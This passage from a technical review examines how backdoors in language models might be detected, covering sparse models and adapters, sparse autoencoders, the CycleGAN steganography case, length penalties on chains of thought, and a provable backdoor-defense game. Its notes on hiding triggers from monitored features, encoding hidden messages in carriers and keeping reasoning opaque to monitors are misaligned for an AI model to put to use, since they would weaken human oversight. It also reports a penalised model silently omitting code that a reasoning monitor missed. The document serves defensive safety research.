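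Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, an older dense language model, with decompositions that have 26.77 million nonzero weights in total, about 32% of the original number. The resulting model had a loss of 3.90, which fell to 3.44 when they adjusted the remaining weights. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text, not counting the text that originally trained GPT-2, while the training from scratch used 2.884 billion.

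On two of four tasks, the two methods gave circuits of similar size and quality. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch did little or no harm to its performance, so that circuit wasn't necessary, while the decomposed model's circuits were. The comparison doesn't show how the decomposition would perform against Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, which keep about 0.1% of their weights instead of 32%. Yan and colleagues also left out the limit on activations when they trained their sparse model. They have applied the decomposition to a model with 27 billion weights, but replaced only one matrix in it.

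The standard version of the decomposition chooses its zeros to reproduce the model's behaviour on sample text, so it may be least accurate on inputs missing from the sample, which could include a backdoor's trigger. Another version uses no text and is fitted to all the weights equally. At 75% sparsity, its error in reproducing one matrix was 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the standard version, but its predictions on ordinary text were worse. An auditor might accept worse predictions to get a more accurate copy of rarely used weights, but Yan and colleagues did not test either version on a model with a backdoor.

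### No test with a planted backdoor

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have planted a known backdoor in a weight-sparse language model and tested whether inspectors can find it. Sparse training probably wouldn't prevent the backdoor, because it keeps the largest weights, and Chen and colleagues found that a backdoor can survive pruning by weight size when the training data keep reinforcing it. It is unknown whether the surviving backdoor would be easy to recognise.

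The closest experiment limits activations instead of weights, and only in an adapter. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* modified LoRA so that only an adapter's few most active units can work on each token. A backdoor made the models repeat a hateful sentence when a prompt began with a certain tag. The table gives typical results for a two-billion-weight Gemma model, in which 8 of the 64 units attached to each matrix could be active. "Ability kept" is the share of the adapter's instruction-following that remained after the backdoor's circuit was removed.

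| Layers with adapters | Circuit size, ordinary LoRA | Circuit size, sparse LoRA | Ability kept, ordinary LoRA | Ability kept, sparse LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 12% |
| 9 | 69.4% | 7.4% | 28% | 98% |
| All 26 | 41.2% | 3.4% | 102% | 103% |

In all 30 matched pairs of sparse and ordinary LoRA adapters, across two models, the sparse adapter had the smaller circuit. Removing the circuit stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of triggered prompts. Removing a random set of the same size usually left the backdoor working in sparse adapters, so the effect was specific to the circuit the search had found. In ordinary LoRA adapters, the random sets were so large that removing one usually stopped the backdoor too.

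This is evidence that sparsity can separate a backdoor from useful behaviour, at least when the adapter spans several layers. But the search compares the same prompts with and without the trigger, so the inspector must already know the trigger. The result therefore applies to understanding and removing a backdoor, and it remains unclear whether sparsity would help discover one.

Finding a small backdoor circuit in a weight-sparse model wouldn't show that the zeros had helped inspectors, because dense models can have small ones too. Yu and colleagues found backdoor circuits in dense Llama and Qwen models that used only 1.7% and 6.8% of the components. A fair test would be to train a dense and a sparse model on the same poisoned data, match them for ability, and give both to inspectors who don't know the trigger.

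## Searching for triggers with sparse autoencoders

Sparse training and sparse adapters can make a backdoor easier to separate from useful behaviour, but someone has to build the sparsity in beforehand. An inspector who receives a finished model can leave it unchanged and examine it with a separate sparse network, usually a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary.

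### Rewriting activations with a few entries

Each dictionary entry is a direction in the layer's activations. The first half of the autoencoder decides how strongly each entry is active, and the second half adds the entries together:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the activations x, b is a constant, each d is an entry's direction and each z its strength. The dictionary has far more entries than the layer has dimensions, so features in superposition can each have their own entry. Training minimises

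L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λK

averaged over a large body of text, where K is the number of entries with a strength above zero and λ is the price of using one.

Suppose the autoencoder can reconstruct an activation with a squared error of 0.02 using three entries, or 0.10 using two. If λ is 0.05, the loss is 0.17 with three entries and 0.20 with two, so the autoencoder uses three. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.32 and 0.30, so it uses two, despite the larger error.

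A small change in the strengths usually leaves K the same, so gradient descent cannot minimise K directly. Barez and colleagues explain that the standard sparse autoencoder therefore penalises the sum of the strengths. It also fixes the length of each direction, because otherwise it could shrink the strengths and lengthen the directions to compensate. The penalty makes the active strengths too low. Two later designs, JumpReLU and top-k, avoid this problem. JumpReLU sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and top-k keeps only the k largest strengths.

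### Entries that detect a trigger and entries that control it

If a backdoor's trigger had its own entry, an inspector could see which words activate that entry and switch it off. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Forensics* on two of the models that Lasnier and colleagues had studied, with one and eight billion weights. These models have one Latin trigger for French and another for German, which work up to 99% of the time.

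Antoun and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 to 131,000 entries on activations from many layers. They then looked for entries that were active at the end of a trigger but not on samples of the models' training text or on ordinary translation requests. The translation requests helped them rule out entries that respond to French or German in general. They scored each entry by F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector and combines the share of triggered prompts that activate the entry with the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts.

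Antoun and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the entries controlled the behaviour. In the removal test, they replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, zeroed up to ten of the best-scoring entries, and counted how many of 100 triggered prompts still switched language. In the steering test, they added one entry's direction to the activations on 100 prompts without a trigger.

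The table shows the best results from a middle layer of the larger model. The "main list" is the list of activations that each layer passes to the next.

| Trigger | Activations read | Best F1 | Prompts switched by steering | Fall in switching after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Main list | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
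| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Main list | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

The numbers in a row can come from different dictionaries, but one dictionary did well on every test for French. Its best entry had an F1 of 0.999, steering switched 89% of prompts, and removal reduced switching from 82% to 3%.

All three places had near-perfect detectors, but only entries in the main list gave much control. The main list accumulates the output of every earlier layer, so it can still carry the signal when one component's output is missing. German was easy to suppress but hard to induce, perhaps because less than 1% of the models' training text was German.

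An entry that is a poor detector can still be used to control switching. In a later layer, the best German entry had an F1 of only 0.27, yet removing it reduced switching by 62 points. In the last layer, removing the best French entries didn't reduce switching. Those entries mostly raised the scores of common French words, so Antoun and colleagues interpret them as signs that the model had already chosen French.

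The smaller model gave less consistent results. In one layer, steering switched 98% of prompts to French, but removal reduced switching by only 5 percentage points. Antoun and colleagues also tried the model with 24 billion weights, but its dictionaries did not train reliably.

In the larger model, the same entry detected both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers where the comparison was possible, while the smaller model had no shared entries in 10 such layers. The crowding prediction suggests more sharing in the smaller model. However, the larger model had larger dictionaries, and a shared entry may respond to unusual Latin phrases in general.

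#### Dictionaries trained without the trigger

The dictionaries behind the table were trained on text in which 1% of the examples contained a trigger. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't add it to the training text. When the dictionaries were trained on the models' ordinary training mixture, in which about 0.02% of the examples contained a trigger, the best French F1 in the later layer fell from 0.87 to 0.30.

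Antoun and colleagues also trained dictionaries on text without triggers. In the middle layer, some entries still detected the triggers fairly well, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Steering with other entries switched more than 90% of prompts to either language. In the later layer, removing entries reduced switching to French from 75% to 39% and switching to German from 92% to 39%.

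These results are encouraging, but Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to choose which entries to examine. An inspector without the trigger would have to pick out a few suspicious entries from tens of thousands, and an entry for French would not look suspicious in a model that can write French.

### The TrojAI experiments

Reese and colleagues report a less successful attempt in the TrojAI programme. They compared two small question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor. The backdoored model answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared anywhere in the text. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries on the MLP output of each of the 12 layers. Many entries looked meaningful, including one that responded to words about quantity and another that responded to words about music and other media.

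To look for a backdoor entry, the researchers collected Wikipedia passages that contained "playfully", passages that contained the harmless word "talkative", and passages chosen at random. They recorded which entries were active on neutral words, such as years and city names, and measured how much the active entries overlapped between passages. If "playfully" activated a backdoor entry, the overlap between its passages and ordinary ones should be lower in the backdoored model than in the clean model.

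The overlap was lower in several layers, but it was also lower when the researchers compared two kinds of harmless passage, so they could not conclude that any entry represented the backdoor. They may have looked in the wrong place, because there was no obvious reason for the backdoor to change how the model represented a year elsewhere in the passage. Antoun and colleagues read the activations at the end of the trigger, where earlier work had shown that the signal passes.

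The TrojAI researchers got better results with a simpler method, although they used it on different models. They averaged the activations on prompts that triggered a backdoor, subtracted the average for other prompts, and measured how far new activations lay along the resulting direction. Across the backdoors in 40 language models, the best layer had an average AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best layer using the test results. The method also requires examples of prompts that trigger the backdoor.

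### A general entry that goes silent

The sparsity penalty can make a dictionary misleading even when its reconstruction is perfect. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry that seems to detect words beginning with S but does not activate on the word "short". Another entry responds to "short" and also represents the fact that the word begins with S. The paper calls this feature absorption, because the specific entry has absorbed part of the general one.

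Absorption reduces the number of active entries. Suppose 10 of every 100 words begin with S, and 2 of those are "short". With separate entries, the S entry is active 10 times and the "short" entry twice, a total of 12. If the "short" entry also includes the S direction, the S entry can stay inactive on those two words, and the total falls to 10. The reconstruction is equally good, so training pushes toward the sparser but misleading dictionary.

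Chanin and colleagues prove that this happens under ideal conditions, with perpendicular features and a specific feature that never appears without the general one. Let p be the share of inputs with both features and q the share with only the general one. If δ measures absorption from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), the penalty is proportional to

p(2 − δ) + q

In the example, p is 0.02 and q is 0.08, so the penalty falls from 0.12 to 0.10 as absorption becomes complete. In the proof, the specific entry's direction can grow longer. If its length is fixed at 1, the entry needs a strength of about 1.41 to cover both features, which still adds less to the penalty than two entries of strength 1.

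Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those that used fewer entries at a time. In one case, they removed the S direction from the "short" entry, and the entry no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, so the absorbed direction had been causing that effect.

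A backdoor could exploit this kind of gap. Suppose a backdoor makes the model write insecure code whenever a trigger appears, and an auditor monitors the dictionary entry for insecure code. If the trigger's entry absorbs the insecure-code direction, the monitored entry could stay inactive when the trigger appears. But the trigger's own entry would then be active, which might help an auditor who examined the whole dictionary.

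The formula also suggests that absorption is a smaller risk when the dictionary's training text contains no triggers, because p is then zero and absorbing the general feature into a trigger entry saves nothing. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have shown absorption hiding a backdoor.

#### Nested dictionaries

The main remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. Its first few entries must reconstruct the activations by themselves, as must a larger group that includes them, and so on. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) says this encourages the autoencoder to put common, general concepts in the early entries. The smallest groups have to work without the more specific entries, so a general entry is less likely to miss cases that a specific one could cover.

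Shi and colleagues report that nested training reduced absorption on the first-letter task from 0.49 to 0.05 in a Gemma model with two billion weights. The nested dictionary used the same number of entries at a time and explained two percentage points less of the variation in the activations. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports similarly strong results from another hierarchical design. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), nested training produced the public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for models with up to 27 billion weights. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that nested training doesn't remove all the faults of sparse autoencoders.

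Less absorption doesn't necessarily give an inspector more control over a backdoor. Antoun and colleagues also tried nested dictionaries, which often detected triggers as well as the JumpReLU dictionaries did. But in the middle layer, steering switched at most 2% of prompts to French, and removal reduced French switching by at most 6 points. The nested dictionaries used 10 or 100 entries at a time, while the JumpReLU dictionaries aimed for one or five, so the nesting itself may not explain the difference in control.

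### What no entry captures

The residue, x − x̂, is whatever a dictionary fails to reconstruct. If a trigger appears in 0.02% of examples, losing its signal completely would barely change the dictionary's average error.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the part of the activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct, in three language models with two to nine billion weights. A linear function of the original activations could predict about half of this error. In the middle layers, the other half remained roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active entries was fixed. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same words as smaller ones, so using a larger dictionary won't necessarily show an inspector what a smaller one missed.

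The part that the formula couldn't predict does not seem to consist mainly of ordinary features missing from the dictionary. When Engels and colleagues trained a new dictionary on each part, the one for the unpredictable part was less accurate at reconstruction than the other, and its entries were harder to interpret. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so an inspector can't dismiss either as noise.

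Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the residue, the variation that the dictionary leaves unexplained. A better method of choosing entries reduced the total by 3% to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Dictionaries from earlier parts of the model explained up to about 10% of the total. The residue still matters for safety work. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) found that it can carry enough information to restore behaviour that researchers had suppressed by controlling selected entries.

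The rarest features in a dictionary are also the least reliable. Barez and colleagues report that retraining a dictionary from a different random start often preserves fewer than half its entries, and that rare features vary the most. An inspector could train several dictionaries and compare them, but this takes more computation, and all of them might leave the same signal in the residue.

Antoun and colleagues may have found the closest case so far of a backdoor signal in the residue. Two dictionaries for the middle layer each had an entry that detected the French trigger perfectly. But when the reconstruction replaced the original activations, the model stopped switching to French altogether, even with every entry intact. The reconstruction evidently lacked something the switch needed, although it included the trigger's detector.

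This doesn't prove that the residue carried the backdoor's signal, because a poor reconstruction could also disrupt the switch by damaging the activations more generally. A direct test would be to add the residue from a triggered prompt to the activations on an ordinary prompt. If the model then switched to French, an inspector who examined only the dictionary's entries would miss part of the backdoor.

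## An image translator that hid the picture in the map

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can lose a faint part of the activations that a later layer needs. A network can also leave a faint signal in its output that another network can use. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found such a signal in an image translator, although nobody had designed the translator to hide anything.

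CycleGAN, a method Zhu and others published in 2017, learns to translate between two kinds of image from unmatched examples. Chu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map Fx, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph Gy.

Training combines two losses. The first comes from two extra networks called discriminators, which learn to tell real images from translated ones. F and G lower this loss by producing images that look real. The second, the cycle-consistency loss, measures how much an image changes when F and G translate it there and back:

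‖GFx − x‖ + ‖FGy − y‖

Its purpose is to preserve content, so that a road in the photograph becomes a road in the same place on the map. But a street map doesn't show roof colour or individual trees, so many photographs that differ in these details have the same correct map. Suppose two of them differ by 10 units. If F gives both the same map, G returns the same picture for both, and its two errors add up to at least 10. The total can be lower only if F gives the two photographs different maps. The discriminators don't penalise a slight difference as long as both maps look ordinary.

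The trained networks did this with a photograph that showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The same area of the map looked solid grey, yet G put the dots back in the right places. Chu and colleagues saw the same effect with nearly every aerial photograph, and when they trained CycleGAN on other kinds of images.

### Amplifying and disturbing the pattern

To find where F had put the missing details, Chu and colleagues increased the contrast around each pixel of a generated map. This revealed a fine pattern in areas that had looked blank. A real map did not show this pattern after the same treatment.

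They then added random noise z to the maps of 50 photographs and measured how much G's output changed on average:

V = average of ‖G(Fx + z) − GFx‖

V came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. But smooth noise, in which neighbouring pixels changed together, had little effect. Chu and colleagues conclude that most of the information about the photograph was in faint variation from pixel to pixel, not in the broad shapes people see as the map.

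To test how the pattern represented objects, Chu and colleagues also edited a tree onto a grass field and recorded how the map changed, then did the same with a tree in a second position. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. The change for one tree extended far beyond the tree, although G could still draw the tree from the nearby pixels alone. When they added the change to the map of a different place, it didn't always produce a tree, so an inspector who had learned what a pattern meant in one map couldn't assume it meant the same in another.

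G also responded to patterns that F had not written. Chu and colleagues could start from almost any map and search for a faint change that made G produce a photograph of their choice. The necessary change became smaller as training continued, so G was evidently becoming more sensitive to faint patterns while F was learning to write them.

### The demand for recovery

The hidden pattern resulted from the training objectives as well as from the lack of detail in maps. The cycle-consistency loss rewarded F for preserving the dots on the roof, and the discriminators rewarded it for making them hard to see. If training had required only realistic maps, preserving the dots would not have lowered F's loss.

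Chu and colleagues attribute the hiding to the loss combined with a difference in entropy, since photographs vary in more ways than maps do. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) also tested CycleGAN without this difference, using it to turn pictures of one animated actor into pictures of another in the same pose. Small amounts of noise still disturbed the reconstruction, which suggests that the networks were hiding information even though the translated picture could have shown all of it visibly. They may have done so because a faint code is easier to learn than a correct translation.

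Bashkirova and colleagues tried two remedies. One added noise to each translated image during training, before the second network reconstructed the original from it. The other added a discriminator trained to tell an original from its reconstruction when given both. On the actor pictures, sensitivity to noise fell from 6.5 to 1.1 with the first remedy and to 2.4 with the second. Translation error fell from 32.5 to 22.2 and 23.6, respectively, so the networks translated better when they relied less on hidden information.

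A network trained with noise is bound to do well on a test that adds noise, but it might still hide information in a sturdier form. Bashkirova and colleagues therefore ran another check, using video game street scenes that CycleGAN had turned into maps that label each object with a colour. They rounded every pixel to the nearest colour in real label maps, which removes faint variation, and then reconstructed the scene. With the extra discriminator, the reconstruction depended more on the visible labels than with the original CycleGAN, but the network still tended to hide the road markings.

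Others put a filter between the two networks. Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, used an image denoiser to reduce the hidden signal in pictures translated from day to night. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) shows that the signal also appears in generated pictures of cell nuclei. *StegoGAN* (2024) instead uses the hidden information to stop the translator from adding objects that aren't in the source image.

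Two other remedies address the cause more directly. Bashkirova and colleagues report getting much better images when they gave less weight to recovering the more detailed kind of picture. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the three-colour map, where F could store the missing details openly, so that an inspector would at least know where to look.

### How much a carrier can hold

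A sender can hide a message only if the carrier (the picture, text or file that conceals it) could acceptably have been different. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks*, measure capacity by the entropy of the sender's choice. If the sender picks version s with probability π(s), the average number of bits the choice can carry is

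H = −Σ π(s) log₂ π(s)

A map can carry 3 hidden bits if it has eight equally likely versions, but none if only one version is permitted. A map of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values. If each value could either stay the same or go up by one level without anyone noticing, the map could carry 196,608 bits, or about 25 kilobytes.

Compression reduces this freedom. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) point out in *On The Limits of Steganography* that the bits in which a sender can safely hide data are redundant by definition, so an efficient compressor might remove them. If two carriers have the same meaning or effect, a lossy compressor needs to keep only one of them. The amount of data a sender can hide is therefore at most the difference between the carrier's size after lossless compression and its size after lossy compression. One of their examples is a mapmaker, who has to make many arbitrary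 decisions about which details of a coastline to include.

In *Information theoretic analysis of steganography*, O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger (1998) treat steganography as a game between a hider and an attacker who tries to disrupt the message. They find that the attacker's best strategies correspond to strategies for compressing data. The JPEG test on CycleGAN's maps is a simple example, since compression removed the fine pattern and left the visible map.

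The limit on capacity does not tell a sender how much is safe to hide. Suppose the message looks like random data, as a well-encrypted message does. Anderson and Petitcolas then write

H(S) = H(C) + H(E)

where C is the original carrier, E the hidden message and S the result. The message makes the carrier more random, and an inspector who knows how random such carriers normally are may notice. Flat areas of a real map have almost no variation, which is why extra contrast was enough to expose CycleGAN's pattern.

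An inspector can destroy a hidden message without finding it. Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish passive inspectors, who only watch for hidden messages, from active ones, who alter everything they handle. If the visible content can be separated from the redundant part, an active inspector can replace the redundant part with noise. If it can't, the inspector can only reduce how much data can be hidden, because too much noise would also spoil the content.

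### An ideal compressor run in reverse

So far, better compression seems to help the inspector, but Anderson and Petitcolas also describe a case in which it helps the sender. They imagine a device that can compress a particular kind of recording or film until no redundancy remains, and can also decompress it. Nearly every string of bits would then be the compressed form of some acceptable recording. A sender could encrypt a message, which makes it look like random bits, and run it through the decompressor to produce an ordinary-sounding recording. The receiver could then compress the recording to recover the encrypted message.

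Suppose, for example, that people answer "yes" half the time, "no" a quarter of the time, and "maybe" and "later" an eighth of the time each. An ideal code assigns these replies the bits 0, 10, 110 and 111, respectively. Decoding the secret bits 0101110 then gives "yes", "no", "later", "yes". Random bits decode to each reply at its usual rate, so the frequencies of the replies wouldn't reveal that they contained a message. Each reply carries 1.75 bits on average, which is the full entropy of the reply distribution.

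The trick fails with an inefficient code. If every reply took five bits, only 4 of the 32 possible strings would be valid, so seven out of eight random strings would decode to nothing.

Anderson and Petitcolas say their argument is not a rigorous proof, because a compressor could be efficient enough for most purposes in information theory even if only a small fraction of random strings decompressed to something acceptable. They conclude that where efficient compression is available, hiding information will usually be "either trivial or impossible, depending on the context". Anderson had already found in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that the theoretical security of hidden messages depends on practical compression being inefficient.

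The two contexts probably differ in how much the sender can choose. A sender who has to pass on one particular picture loses room to hide a message when compression leaves only one way to represent that picture. If the sender can choose any picture, the choice can carry the message, and the sender can use a perfect compressor to make it look natural. CycleGAN's F was closer to the first case because the roads on the map had to match the photograph, so it could vary only details that didn't affect how the map looked.

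### Estimates for weights and text

The same reasoning gives rough limits for a compressed language model. Cutting seven billion weights from 16 bits to 4 removes 84 billion bits, or 10.5 of the original 14 gigabytes, so the removed bits can't have held more hidden data than that. They almost certainly held less, because some of them affected the model's ordinary behaviour and others were predictable. Suppose lossless compression could shrink the 16-bit file to 10 gigabytes, and the 4-bit file, at 3.5 gigabytes, still did everything its users wanted. Anderson and Petitcolas's limit would then be the difference, 6.5 gigabytes.

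Quantization therefore removes much of the space where information could be hidden, but a lot remains. If a thousandth of the remaining 3.5 gigabytes were free to vary, it could store 3.5 megabytes, enough for several novels. A backdoor may need much less, since a rank-one adapter with 6,144 numbers takes up about 12 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. Storage capacity also doesn't show what a model does, and rounding can activate behaviour that the discarded digits had suppressed.

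A text's capacity is its number of tokens times the average entropy of each token, given the tokens before it. If a 100-token text has 2 bits of entropy per token, it can carry at most 200 bits. At the same entropy per token, a 40-token version can carry only 80. To carry 200 bits, it would need 5 bits per token, which is like choosing among 32 equally likely tokens at each step instead of 4.

Shortening a text may well make its average token less predictable, because an editor usually cuts filler first. Suppose 60 of 100 tokens are filler with 0.5 bits each, and the other 40 have 4.25 bits each. Removing the filler shortens the text by 60% but lowers its capacity only from 200 bits to 170. Even a 60% loss of capacity might not matter, since a single bit is enough to signal yes or no to another program.

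### Rewarding short reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Long reasoning is expensive, so developers have a reason to reward shorter reasoning. An inspector who reads it for signs of unwanted behaviour might then see less of what influenced the answer.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, trained models with up to seven billion weights on mathematics problems. A wrong answer earned nothing, and a correct one earned

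1 − α × sigmoid(z)

where α sets the strength of the penalty and z is the number of standard deviations by which the response is longer than the average correct response to the same problem. With α at 0.4, a correct response of average length earns 0.80, and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89. With α at 0.1, the larger model's responses to one set of problems shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,600, and its accuracy fell by 2.2%. Arora and Zanette found that the shorter reasoning was generally less wordy but had the same content. The models also checked their work and changed course less often.

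They then tested whether the reasoning was faithful, meaning that it revealed what had influenced the answer. They gave the larger model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer D. When the hint changed the model's answer, they counted the reasoning as faithful if it contained a word such as "Stanford" or "professor". The share counted as faithful was 0.62 before training, 0.58 with the weakest penalty, and between 0.48 and 0.52 with the three stronger ones. Arora and Zanette conclude that more compression generally makes models less faithful, but the score didn't fall steadily across the three stronger penalties.

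*Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a later write-up of a short research project by Luc Feron and a colleague, reports the opposite result under a stricter test. They used a language model to judge whether the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer. Reasoning that mentions the professor's view but then states that the model will work independently passes the keyword test but fails this one. Under the stricter test, faithfulness rose with the length penalty, even in Arora and Zanette's own models, and also in two others with four and eight billion weights. When Feron and the colleague counted mentions instead, they largely reproduced the earlier decline.

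Both results can be true if training removes passing mentions of the hint but keeps statements that the answer depends on it. The stricter test is closer to what an inspector wants to know, though it relies on another model's judgement. Shorter answers were more faithful to begin with, but that could explain at most about 41% of the rise in the most heavily penalised model. Feron and the colleague couldn't explain the rest. They found that faithfulness depended heavily on where in the prompt they put the hint, so neither set of percentages is likely to hold for reasoning in general.

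In the same project, one decision did not appear in the model's reasoning. A heavily penalised model had to move a function out of a large piece of code and return all the code. On two tasks, it often stopped early and left out later functions that needed no changes. A language model that read the reasoning could not detect the omission. When Feron and the colleague rearranged the code so that a later function needed a change, the model's performance recovered fully.

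Length penalties can also change behaviour without making the reasoning harder to read. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of shortening reasoning in Qwen3-8B, including one that rewards the model for keeping to a length limit and one that removes individual tokens. On a test that mixes harmful and harmless requests, both methods cut the output from 682 tokens to about 500. The share of requests the model handled correctly fell from 68.8% to 58.0% with the first method but only to 65.3% with the second, so the loss depended on the shortening method as well as the length. They did not measure whether people could still follow the reasoning.

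An unreadable chain of thought doesn't show that developers rewarded brevity. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, which learned to reason through rewards for the final result, often mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible.

As of early December 2026, there is little direct evidence that rewarding short reasoning makes it illegible, and the evidence on faithfulness conflicts. The training in these experiments rewarded short text that led to correct answers, but it had no discriminator to penalise text that looked odd, and a discriminator was part of what produced CycleGAN's hidden pattern. If a model developed a private shorthand under such training, a reader would probably notice it, even if they couldn't understand it. Training that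 also rewarded the reasoning for looking ordinary to a monitor would be closer to CycleGAN's.

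## What can be proved about detecting backdoors

Experiments can test a detector only against known attacks, so a new one might still defeat it. A proof can cover every possible attack, but only in a setting simple enough to define exactly. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines such a setting as a game between an attacker and a defender. It shows that the defender's best possible result depends on the variety of the attacker's options, which compression can limit.

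### The game

The game uses a fixed class of functions, each of which maps an input to 0 or 1. The class could be all the functions that a network of a certain design can compute.

1. The attacker picks an original function f from the class and decides how often each input occurs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* in the same way as it picks ordinary inputs.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
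4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which it is.

The defender can read the whole function, including any weights, and run it on other random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The defender's confidence is the probability of winning against the strongest possible attacker, and guessing gives one half.

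The defender judges a single input, as a run-time check does, and doesn't have to decide whether a function contains a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues chose this version of the problem because earlier work had shown that the harder task can be infeasible.

### Why the trigger must be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could not tell the original function from the backdoored one. The attacker could take two functions that differ on a few inputs, call either one the original, and use one of those inputs as the trigger.

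The attacker must also choose f before seeing the trigger. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all the others, and all inputs are equally likely. The trigger is then almost certainly an input on which f outputs 0. The backdoored function has to output 1 there, so the defender will almost always win by rejecting any input that gives a 1.

If the attacker could see the trigger first, they could choose an f that outputs 1 only on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, they would see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with an unrelated random input, so they could only guess which function they had.

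Real attackers choose their triggers, such as a particular pair of sunglasses, so guarantees from this game don't cover them. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges a similar weakness. The Center wanted to model deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training but misbehaves when it sees signs that training is over. Such a system's own reasoning would determine when it misbehaves, whereas the game draws the trigger at random.

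### VC dimension

The main theorem is stated in terms of the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which measures the variety of functions in a class. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

*Lecture 4* (Krishnamurthy, 2017) gives the example of threshold functions, which output 1 for every number at or above some cut-off. They shatter the single number 0.5, since a cut-off of 0.4 labels it 1 and a cut-off of 0.6 labels it 0. But they can't shatter a pair such as 0.3 and 0.7, because no cut-off labels the smaller number 1 and the larger number 0. So the VC dimension is 1, even though there are infinitely many cut-offs.

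Another example is the class of upright rectangles on a plane, which label points inside them 1 and points outside them 0. Its VC dimension is 4. Among any five points, a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest must also contain the remaining one, so no rectangle can leave out only that point.

When a class of functions shatters a set of inputs, a function's outputs on all but one of them give no information about its output on the last. A low VC dimension helps the defender because outputs on some inputs then constrain the outputs on others.

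### The defender's best possible result

Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence a defender can guarantee is

1 − c × d × ε

or one half, if that is larger. Here d is the VC dimension, and c stays between fixed limits as d grows. More exactly, some defender can always reach 1 − 15dε, and no defender can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. The table shows both limits for a class with a VC dimension of 1,000.

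| Largest share of inputs the backdoor may change | Confidence a defender can reach | Confidence no defender can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

Backdoors that change a function's output on fewer inputs are easier to defend against. When a backdoor is present, the defender sees only the backdoored function and has to infer the original function's answers from it. That inference is more reliable when the attacker has changed fewer outputs.

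The upper limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes d inputs that the class shatters, makes d − 1 of them occur with probability ε each, and gives the last one the remaining probability. The attacker labels the d − 1 rare inputs at random and, if one of them is the trigger, flips its label. A flipped random label is still random, so when one of these inputs appears, the defender can only guess whether its label was flipped. The rare inputs appear with total probability (d − 1)ε, and the defender loses half the time when they do.

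#### Predicting and voting

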